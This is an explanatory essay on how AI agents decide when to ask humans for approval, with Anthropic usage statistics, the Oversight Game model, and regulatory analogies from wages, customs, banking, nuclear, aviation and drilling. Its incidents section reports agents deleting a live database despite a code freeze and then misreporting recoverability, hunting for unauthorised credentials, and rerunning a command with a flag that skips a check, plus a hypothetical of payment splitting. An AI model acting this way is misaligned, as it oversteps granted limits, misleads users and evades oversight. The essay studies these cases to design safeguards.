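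The agent could not exceed the scope even if that seemed to be in the user's interest, and any agents it delegated work to had the same limits. OpenAI wanted the scope recorded in a form that software could check, with fields for the maximum cost and the permitted tools. The agent proposes the limits, and a program can then enforce them. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

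Under the 2025 version, the model was supposed to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding when the user's goals were unclear. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup, do a trial run, or write down how to undo the damage. It was also supposed to prefer actions it could reverse itself over those the user would have to reverse. These precautions help even when the agent wrongly decides not to ask.

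Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The version published in January 2026 acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid these delays, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions, because pausing is usually most worthwhile just before one. This guidance is close to the cost rule for review but gives no numbers, so the model has to estimate both the harm and the loss from delay.

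Both documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow such documents.

### How often Claude asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how agents and users divide the work of judging when human input is needed. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API.

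Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than interruptions did. The study used Claude to sort samples of 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions by their cause.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
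| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

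Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval before acting, which is escalation in the strict sense. Most of the others concerned what the user wanted or what Claude needed to continue. Such questions can still prevent harm, because an agent that asks which branches to delete doesn't have to guess.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

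That interpretation is plausible, but users mostly interrupted to supply information or to stop work that was taking too long, which doesn't show that they were catching dangerous actions. Someone who interrupts also has to be watching and react in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in under a second. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

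Anthropic's own staff also intervened less over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. There may have been less to correct, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse oversight.

The tool calls from customers' agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

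Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each could review them all in 40 minutes. Requiring approval for every irreversible action would then be feasible.

The average doesn't apply to every agent. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where tools that store earlier versions make most edits easy to undo. For an agent that answers customers' emails, a large share of actions would be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data because of its privacy rules. Some of the actions may have been simulated. A deployer can get a better figure by classifying a few hundred actions from its own logs.

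### Whether the questions come at the right time

The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks when it should. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 tasks, 100 of which contain a decision the user would want to make, and each agent asks 150 questions. The first asks about 90 of those decisions, and its other 60 questions are unnecessary. The second asks about only 20 of them, and its other 130 questions are unnecessary. A study that only counts questions would give both agents the same result, although the second makes 80 of the user's decisions without permission and the first makes 10.

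Anthropic takes the increase in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. To measure how often an agent wrongly asks or fails to ask, someone would have to decide for each task whether it should have asked, including tasks where it didn't.

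DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that many models were overconfident. This gives some reason for concern, because an overconfident agent that asks only when its confidence falls below a set level will ask too rarely. The bias varied between models, so a deployer has to measure it for the model it uses, and again after an upgrade.

### The Oversight Game

An agent could also learn from experience with its overseer when to ask. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a human. At each step, an existing model proposes an action. The agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead.

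The human therefore can't stop an agent that chooses to act, which is the opposite of an enforced threshold. Overman and Bayati made this assumption to represent situations where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate what makes an agent defer willingly. The game also includes a form of careless approval, because an agent that asks a trusting human gets the same result as one that never asked.

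Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the change can't make the human worse off. It requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, there is a shared score, Φ, and whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's own expected value changes by exactly as much as Φ. For the agent, switching from asking to acting therefore gives

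agent's gain = Φ(act) − Φ(ask)

The human's value consists of Φ plus a term U, which depends only on the agent's strategy, so the same switch gives

human's gain = Φ(act) − Φ(ask) + U(act) − U(ask)

If the agent gains, Φ has risen, so the human gains too unless U falls by more than Φ rises. Overman and Bayati rule this out with an "ask-burden" assumption, which reflects the idea that asking is a burden.

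The theorem's guarantee depends on its assumptions. Suppose a retailer rewards its agent for every refund it completes, whether or not the refund is correct. The agent gains by not asking about a suspicious refund, and the retailer may lose $400. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the retailer's rewards violate at least one of the assumptions. Overman and Bayati accept this limit and present the assumptions as specifications that a designer should meet by setting the costs and penalties. The theorem can therefore guide the design of an agent's incentives, but it gives no assurance about an agent whose incentives are unknown.

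A second theorem covers the case where both players receive the same reward, which penalises safety violations and the effort of asking and overseeing. One safe combination of strategies needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without making it unsafe.

The players may still settle on something worse. Take a $400 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong, and suppose that asking costs $1, overseeing costs $1, and a human who oversees a request catches 80% of errors. The expected cost to both players is then:

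| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | $8 | $9 |
| Agent asks | $9 | $3.60 |

The best combination is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But if the human trusts everything, asking only adds a dollar of cost, and if the agent never asks, so does overseeing. Neither can improve the outcome alone, so the $8 combination of not asking and trusting is also stable. Players who learn separately in a potential game are guaranteed to approach a stable combination, but not necessarily the best one. An agent that learns from an overseer who approves requests unread could therefore learn to stop asking. A deployer that trains an agent this way should make sure that the overseer checks the requests.

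In the first of two experiments, the researchers put lava in the way of an agent that had learned an efficient route across a grid. The simulated human did not know the goal and, when overseeing, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. Learning separately, the agent came to ask near the lava and the human came to oversee there, and neither did so in the safe areas. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

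The other experiment used simulated office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, where an agent might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock or make a trade without confirming the details. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human. They learned to concentrate questions and oversight on the risky steps, and safety violations fell.

A model played the human, so the experiment didn't test how people respond. A model doesn't tire after 50 requests, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The results show that an agent can learn when to ask if someone reliable answers, but it might not learn the same from an inattentive person.

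### Agents that went ahead

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

The threshold in this case was as low as possible, since the agent had to ask about every change. The agent disobeyed, and no permission setting stopped it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage if an agent ignores its instructions again. The agent was also wrong about restoring the data, which shows that a system can be unsafe if it lets an agent decide which actions are reversible.

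Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for access, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens. The user had not authorised this, and the tokens might have belonged to a different task. The agent failed to ask, but its permissions were also too broad, because they gave it access to credentials it didn't need.

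In another case, a command to release software failed an automated check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. The threshold had worked the first time, but the agent's permissions should not have let it skip the check. A deployer can prevent this by having the server reject that option when an agent makes the request.

The agent that deleted old branches from a shared server had the access to do so, and nobody had forbidden it, but it misjudged when to ask. One question about which branches the user meant would have prevented the mistake.

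Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the agent's own judgment can help more with some than with others. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of, as in the search for tokens. Training it to ask could plausibly correct this. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as believing that a shared database is a test copy. It may then see no reason to ask, unless it has learned to confirm such facts before deleting anything.

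The third reason is that an attacker who uses prompt injection can also tell the agent not to ask. The fourth is that an agent might pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic doesn't currently see in practice. Such an agent would have a motive to avoid asking. In both cases, the safeguard has to work without the agent's cooperation.

A deployer can therefore safely let an agent ask more questions than fixed rules require, but should be much more careful about letting it skip required ones. Letting the agent ask about a suspicious $30 invoice leads to a few needless questions, while letting it decide that a $40,000 refund needs no approval could cost the deployer the whole amount.

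## Small harms that add up

An agent that stays below its escalation threshold can still do serious harm, because it may take millions of small actions that nobody reviews. Employers, customs agencies and accountants have all had trouble with amounts that seemed too small to deal with individually.

### One person's risk and everyone's

A risk can be negligible for each person but not for everyone together, as with the 5,000 towns that each disregarded the same chemical. The National Academies give the example of a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. Among 1,000 people, the expected toll is one death every thousand years. Among 230 million people, roughly the US population at the time, it is 230 deaths a year.

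Limits on individual risk work well when a few people face a high risk, but badly when a great many face a low one. A deployer therefore needs a limit on the harm to any one customer and another on the total harm to all customers, the same two kinds of limit that the NRC set for radiation.

The number of hazards matters too. If drinking water contained 300 chemicals, each carrying an annual cancer risk of one in ten million, the combined annual risk would be about one in 33,000. The National Academies observe that proposed negligible levels were typically higher for radiation than for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation. By the same reasoning, a company that runs 40 agents should allow each of them less unreviewed harm than a company that runs one.

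### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, which the New Statesman retells. A torturer who turns a victim's dial from one to 1,000 causes agony, which is obviously wrong. If 1,000 torturers each turn the dials of 1,000 victims by a single step, the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes a perceptible difference to anyone. If only perceptible harm counts, none of the torturers has done anything wrong.

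Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of the harm it does together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such effects on large numbers of people, and mentions the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak as real cases. But she finds all three of Parfit's main arguments "highly questionable". *Reasons and Persons* also prompted a debate about how wrong these acts are. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone about to inflict a tiny harm on each of many people may sometimes be liable to be killed in defence of those people.

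In Derek Parfit's "Harmless Torturers" example, a thousand torturers together cause severe pain, though none of them makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. A threshold for single actions would let all of them proceed. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each run a search at the same time, and each search uses 0.1% of a shared database's capacity. No single search slows the database noticeably, but together they leave no capacity for customers. Unlike the torturers' acts, most of these searches are useful, so the deployer has to limit the total rather than ban them.

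### Unpaid minutes at Starbucks

Douglas Troester worked at a Starbucks in California. According to WHDH's news story *Court*, he spent four to ten minutes a day after clocking out setting the alarm, locking the front door and walking colleagues to their cars. Over 17 months this came to 12 hours and 50 minutes, worth $102.67 at $8 an hour. A federal court rejected his claim because the time was minimal.

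The California Supreme Court's *Troester v. Starbucks Corporation* (2018) held that state law does not let employers routinely require unpaid minutes of work. The UCL Practitioner's blog post *Supreme Court reconfirms importance of wage and hour class actions* (2018) quotes the court's reasoning. The judges pointed out that the $102.67 at issue would buy a week's groceries or a month of bus fares. In 1946, the US Supreme Court had suggested that employers could disregard trifling amounts of time. The California judges thought that phones and tablets had since made it easier to record a few minutes of work, and that class actions now let many people sue together over sums too small to sue for alone.

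Both changes reduce the cost of dealing with each small amount. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, no one would bring it over $102.67, but 10,000 workers with the same claim together have more than $1 million at stake.

The News Tribune reported that Starbucks' lawyers had warned of "innumerable lawsuits over a few seconds of time". The court left room for that concern by limiting its ruling to work that recurs regularly. It did not decide whether employers must pay for work that is very irregular or brief. In *California Supreme Court Holds That Employees Must Be Paid for Routinely Worked Minutes off the Clock*, the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that a concurring opinion gave possible examples, such as starting up a computer or occasionally spending a minute helping a customer. Employers may still round working time if the rounding is neutral and does not underpay people over time.

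Neutrality matters for agents too, because errors that all go in one direction add up instead of canceling out. An agent that rounds each bill to the nearest dollar will charge about the right total over a year. One that always rounds up will overcharge by about 50 cents a bill, or $10,000 a day on 20,000 bills.

### A billion parcels a year

In 1938 Congress let customs officials waive the duty on goods worth up to $1, because collecting it cost more than it was worth. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) reports that Congress raised the limit to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016, and that the agency handled 139 million exempt parcels in 2015 and 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year.

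The exemption had a daily cap for each person, and officials could refuse it if they had reason to believe someone had split an order to avoid duty. But the cap didn't limit how many people used the exemption, so a million shoppers could each order a $40 coat duty-free on the same day.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection argues that this volume of parcels defeated the purpose of the duty exemption. But volume multiplies the cost of collecting duty as well as the duty itself, so it can't be the whole explanation. If it costs $5 to collect $3, waiving the duty saves $2 on one parcel and $2 billion on a billion parcels.

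The agency gives other reasons that complete the explanation. Electronic filing has made duty much cheaper to collect, and new tariffs have increased the duty owed on many goods. If the cost of collection falls to 50 cents and the duty rises to $6, the government gives up $5.50 on each exempt parcel, or about $7.5 billion a year on 1.36 billion parcels. Officers still had to review each exempt entry, often with only a vague description of the contents. People also exploited the exemption by undervaluing goods or hiding drugs and guns among the parcels.

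President Trump ended the de minimis exemption for Chinese goods, then suspended it for most imports starting 29 August 2025. In June 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection wrote the suspension into its regulations, with a parallel rule for post, *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026). A trade court upheld the president's suspension in August, according to AFP's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). Congress has repealed the exemption, effective 1 July 2027.

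Closing the exemption also affected people who had used it honestly. Some Americans order cheaper prescription drugs from countries such as Canada, and patient groups warned that new filing requirements for mail could delay those orders or make them more expensive. Choudhury (2026) reports in *US delays small imports rule that raised alarm over prescription drug costs* that the agency has postponed these requirements from October to 20 January 2027.

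The EU similarly exempted consignments worth up to €150 from customs duty. There were 4.6 billion such parcels in 2024, 91% of them from China, according to the Council of the EU's *EU action on the influx of small parcels*, and nearly six billion in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *What to expect as EU small parcel levy kicks in* (2026). Sellers abused the limit by splitting consignments and understating their value. Estimates quoted by EU Transition Pathways, an EU website, suggest that as many as 65% of small parcels were undervalued.

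*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/382* (2026) abolished the exemption from 1 July 2026. Until July 2028, most of these parcels incur a flat duty of €3 for each type of item, so a parcel with two toys, a coat and three bottles of shampoo costs €9. This is crude, because a cheap toy and an expensive coat incur the same charge, but customs officers can apply it now, while the EU builds a central data system to calculate the exact duty. The flat duty covers post and sellers registered in an EU scheme for paying VAT. The European Commission must check every month whether sellers are switching to other routes to avoid it.

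### Splitting a transaction

Banks have long had to deal with customers who split transactions. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat a person's deposits at all its US branches during one business day as a single transaction, if it knows that they belong together. The three deposits would therefore trigger a report if made on one day, but not if made on different days.

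A second rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), covers that gap by prohibiting structuring, or arranging transactions to evade the reporting requirement. QuickCEN's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx) General Definitions* defines structuring to include deposits spread over several days or banks, even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 in a day.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) uses a 12-month running total for related payments to a business. A car dealer who receives three cash payments of $4,000 for the same car, in January, March and May, must report the payments within 15 days of the May payment, which brings the total to $12,000.

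An agent can split a payment without meaning to evade anything. Suppose a retailer owes a customer $600, and its agent may pay up to $250 without asking. If the system stops the $600 payment, the agent may find that three payments of $200 go through and conclude that it has solved the problem. The ban on structuring depends on a person's purpose, which is hard to establish for a language model. A deployer should add up related payments whatever their purpose, as banks do with transactions made on the same day.

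### Errors that stay on the books

A trivial yearly error in a company's accounts can add up to a large one. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), written by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives companies guidance on such errors. In its main example, a company overstates its expenses by $20 each year, so after five years its accounts overstate what it owes by $100.

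Companies had two ways to measure the error. The "rollover" method counts only the error in the current year's income, and the "iron curtain" method counts the whole error left on the balance sheet at year-end.

| Situation | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, error uncorrected | $20 | $20 |
| Year 3, error uncorrected | $20 | $60 |
| Year 5, error uncorrected | $20 | $100 |
| Year 5, company removes the whole error | $80 | $0 |

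Suppose the company ignores errors below $50. With the rollover method it would never correct this one, while the iron curtain method would catch it in the third year. But the iron curtain method misses an error in the last row, where the balance sheet is right but this year's expenses are $80 too low, because $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years. The SEC's staff therefore tell companies to use both methods, and to adjust their accounts if either gives an amount large enough to matter to investors.

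The staff knew of companies that had relied on the rollover method until an error was so large that removing it would distort a whole year's income. Some then concluded that they should leave the error in the accounts forever.

An agent's mistakes can accumulate even if it stays below a monthly limit. If an agent mistakenly gives 20 more people access to confidential folders each month, a limit of 50 mistakes a month will never stop it, but after five months 100 people will have access they shouldn't have. The deployer should count both new mistakes and those not yet corrected. It should also correct them early, because withdrawing access from 100 people at once may interrupt work that has come to depend on it.

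### Twenty thousand refunds a day

Suppose the retailer's agent pays 20,000 refunds a day, and 1% of them are wrong, each losing the retailer $30. The losses total $6,000 a day, or $2.19 million a year. Having a person review every refund at $2 each would cost $40,000 a day and save $4,800 if reviewers caught 80% of the errors. Under the cost rule, the refunds should therefore go unreviewed whether there is one or 20,000.

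If the errors were underpayments, about 73,000 customers a year would lose $30 each. As with Troester's wages, the money might matter more to them than to the retailer, so the retailer should include their loss in the calculation.

A much cheaper check can change whether checking is worthwhile, as electronic filing did for customs duty. An automated check at two cents a refund would cost $400 a day. Even if it caught only half of the errors, it would save $3,000 a day.

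A large total also justifies spending on improvements whose cost doesn't depend on the number of refunds. Suppose half of the errors happen because the agent pays twice when a customer both e-mails and fills in a form. If engineers can fix this for $20,000, the retailer saves $3,000 a day and recovers the cost in a week, while a shop that pays 20 refunds a day would need 18 years to recover it.

Someone has to discover the shared cause first, and sampling is a good way to do it. Reviewing 200 random refunds a day costs $400 and prevents only about $48 in losses, so it fails the cost rule. But after 30 days and $12,000, reviewers will have found about 48 wrong refunds, probably enough to notice that half of them are duplicates. An error that affects one refund in 100,000, however, will happen every five days but appear in this 1% sample only about once in 500 days.

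Running totals take almost no effort to keep and work best against harm concentrated in one place. If the agent escalates whenever a customer's refunds over 30 days exceed $250, the ninth false claim for $30 will go to a human reviewer. All copies of the agent must share the same total. If 50 copies each keep their own, the customer can collect $240 from each, or $12,000 in all, without triggering a review.

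The retailer could also track the daily total of refunds to all customers. If refunds average $30, the agent pays out about $600,000 on a normal day, and an alert at $700,000 would catch a sudden fault that made it pay every fifth refund twice. The alert would probably also go off after Christmas, when many people return gifts, but checking one false alarm takes far less time than reviewing thousands of refunds. It would never catch the steady loss of $6,000 a day, which is only 1% of the total and smaller than the normal daily variation.

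Some harm is visible only when a reviewer considers several steps together. Suppose an agent changes a customer's e-mail address, resets the password and sends a $200 refund to a new card. Each step is routine, but a thief who had taken over the account would request the same sequence. A running total would not reveal this, because there is only one refund.

Judging the steps as one action can also make review worthwhile. With the same error and catch rates, a $2 review of a $600 refund prevents $4.80 of expected loss. If the agent pays the refund in six parts of $100 and applies the cost rule to each part, each review would prevent only 80 cents of expected loss, so the agent asks about none of them.

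Deciding which steps belong together is difficult. If a chain of steps is too short, harmful combinations escape review, and if it covers everything the agent does in a day, almost every chain will need review. The agent shouldn't decide this itself, since it could then divide a task into harmless-looking pieces. US customs officials looked for parcels that belonged to a single order, and a retailer's software can similarly group steps by order number or by customer.

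None of these remedies helps with harm spread thinly over many companies. If the same fault in an agent costs each of 5,000 retailers $40 a month, no retailer has much reason to investigate. The agent's developer could find the fault and prevent $200,000 in monthly losses, but only if retailers report errors that are too small to matter to them.

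## When regulated firms judged their own changes minor

A threshold also fails when someone places a serious risk below it. In regulated industries, the company that wants to change its equipment often decides whether the change is minor enough not to need the regulator's approval. The company usually knows the equipment best, but it saves time and money if it calls the change minor. At the San Onofre nuclear plant and on the Boeing 737 MAX, companies made such judgments about equipment that later failed. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the regulator had treated a class of drilling plans as minor.

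### New steam generators at San Onofre

A US nuclear plant operates under a licence that rests on a detailed safety analysis of its design. To amend the licence, the operator must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which gives public notice and lets people request a hearing. Plants make too many changes to apply for each one, so a rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets operators make some without the NRC's prior approval.

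The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires the operator to seek an amendment if a change meets any of eight criteria. Four apply if the change causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an important malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two apply if the change makes possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes to the limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material and departures from the calculation methods in the safety analysis. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without an amendment and send the NRC brief descriptions of these changes at least every 24 months.

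The operator compares each change with the plant as already modified, so minimal increases can add up. If "minimal" meant 5%, ten successive changes could raise the frequency of an accident by 63% without any needing approval.

Southern California Edison used the rule to replace San Onofre's steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through tubes and boils the water around them. It replaced Unit 2's in January 2010 and Unit 3's a year later. Edison concluded that it needed an amendment for some related changes, such as new criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, but not for the generators themselves. NRC inspectors reviewed its evaluation for Unit 2 and found nothing wrong.

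On 31 January 2012, one of Unit 3's new generators began to leak. Edison shut the unit down and found that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other. It estimated that the leak exposed a member of the public to at most 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. The serious harm was the loss of the plant. Edison asked to run Unit 2 at 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a licence amendment. Edison announced the permanent closure of both units on 7 June, and the NRC's commissioners later vacated the ruling as moot.

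### Whether a licence review would have found the fault

The tubes vibrated because the water and steam around them flowed more violently than the designers had calculated. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, examined whether Edison had needed a license amendment and whether the NRC's review of one could have revealed the problem.

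World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that Edison should have requested an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Utility Dive makes the weaker claim that an amendment review might have revealed the flaw. The inspector general also found that the NRC had missed a chance in 2009 to spot weaknesses in Edison's evaluation. At least 14 calculation methods in the plant's safety analysis had changed with the new generators, but Edison's initial screening mentioned none of them.

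The NRC's staff disagreed about how much this mattered. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, call the problems with the evaluation "tangential" to the cause of the leak. Edison hadn't recognised the design error, so it could not have considered it when applying the eight criteria. The criteria determine who must approve a change. Operators are supposed to verify the design beforehand under separate quality rules, which the NRC found Edison had broken. The NRC also found a minor violation of 10 CFR 50.59, over a switch from one computer program to another, but judged that the switch would never have needed approval. The staff concluded that Edison had been entitled to proceed without an amendment for the generators.

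The staff are right that applying the criteria more carefully would probably have led to the same answer, because Edison would have relied on the same faulty calculations. But a full review might still have caught the fault, because NRC specialists would have had a reason to examine the design itself and might have questioned the calculations. The former official's confidence is also hard to assess, because the official gave that opinion after the tubes had failed, when it was already clear where to look.

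The NRC's records were also weak. World Nuclear News reports that the plant submitted six updates to its safety analysis over ten years and that NRC staff documented reviews of only two. Earlier inspections had found that the analysis omitted many changes to the generators over 25 years. An operator can't reliably judge whether a change is minimal if its description of the existing plant is out of date.

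### How the 737 MAX's flight software grew

The 737 MAX, certified in 2017, is a version of an airliner from 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could set it off. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

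Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A higher rating requires stronger evidence that the failure is unlikely or that the aircraft can withstand it. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest level. Indonesian investigators found that a higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed significant problems with the design (Insurance Journal, 2019).

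Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, and each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds. The limit rose to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian final report, quoted by AirInsight.

The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second and that Boeing assumed a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The report presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA (the Federal Aviation Administration), NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The table shows how far a single activation could move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second.

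| Time before the pilot responds | With a limit of 0.6 degrees | With a limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the original limit, the stabiliser moved equally far whether a pilot took four seconds to respond or ten, but under the new limit it moved more than twice as far for the slower pilot. The first activation lasted about ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. Quadrupling the limit made the rating depend much more on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. It did not make the failure four times as dangerous, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speeds.

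The limit also applied only to each activation, so it did not cap the total movement. After a pilot corrected the stabiliser, MCAS could move it again five seconds later. On Lion Air flight 610 it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. Similarly, an agent that may pay any number of small refunds can pay out a large total.

### A second assessment with the same gap

Official accounts differ on whether Boeing reconsidered the rating after the 2016 change. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had pilots evaluate the revised MCAS in a motion simulator and kept the rating of "major". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments, and that some certification documents never described the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Both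 accounts can be true if Boeing repeated the simulator evaluation without revising all the documents the FAA relied on.

Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment also left out the most likely cause of the failure. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Pilots on the accident flights had to deal with several problems at once instead of the single one tested.

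The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded in the way Boeing had assumed. The assumption still had some basis, because the same aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the Lion Air crash, and that crew eventually switched off the automatic stabiliser controls and landed safely.

Boeing also made a questionable assumption about a more severe failure, one rated "hazardous", which may have a probability of at most one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the MCAS failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the system itself needed a failure probability of only one in 10,000. The review team considered this a non-standard use of the figure. A deployer would make a similar calculation if it discounted an agent's deletion errors because the agent rarely works on the live database.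 The discount is valid only if the two events are independent, and they are not if the agent's typical error is to mistake the live database for a test copy.

### Who checked Boeing's work

The FAA lets qualified companies certify some of their own work. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people did this on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of 45 people oversaw it. The FAA initially kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated the review to Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the unit's engineers, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the unit's structure did not ensure their independence.

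The same inspector general also found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the changes to MCAS, according to AIN (2020), an aviation news service. FAA flight test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, and the team thought a formal analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. However, the NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer who followed that guidance might have accepted them too. The team's conclusion about the stabiliser still seems sound, because an engineer could have compared its strength with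 the elevator's without assuming anything about reaction times.

The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and investigators also drew different lessons from this. In a statement published by AJOT, the Republican leaders of the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee agreed that the process had been followed and blamed assumptions that they said now needed re-evaluation. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, treats two crashes of a "compliant" airplane as proof that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The international team found that the rule for changed aircraft worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how they interacted, which supports part of each view. The inspector general still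 lists its recommendation to update that rule as open.

### The exclusion that covered Deepwater Horizon

US agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. To save effort, an agency can define a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, individually or together, and approve them without a detailed study. Such a class is called a categorical exclusion, and it works like an escalation threshold based on a list of action types.

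The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had excluded most exploration plans in the central and western Gulf of Mexico from detailed environmental review since the 1980s. In 2009 it applied this exclusion to BP's plan for the Macondo well, which lay under nearly 5,000 feet of water. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at the well killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil escaped for 87 days.

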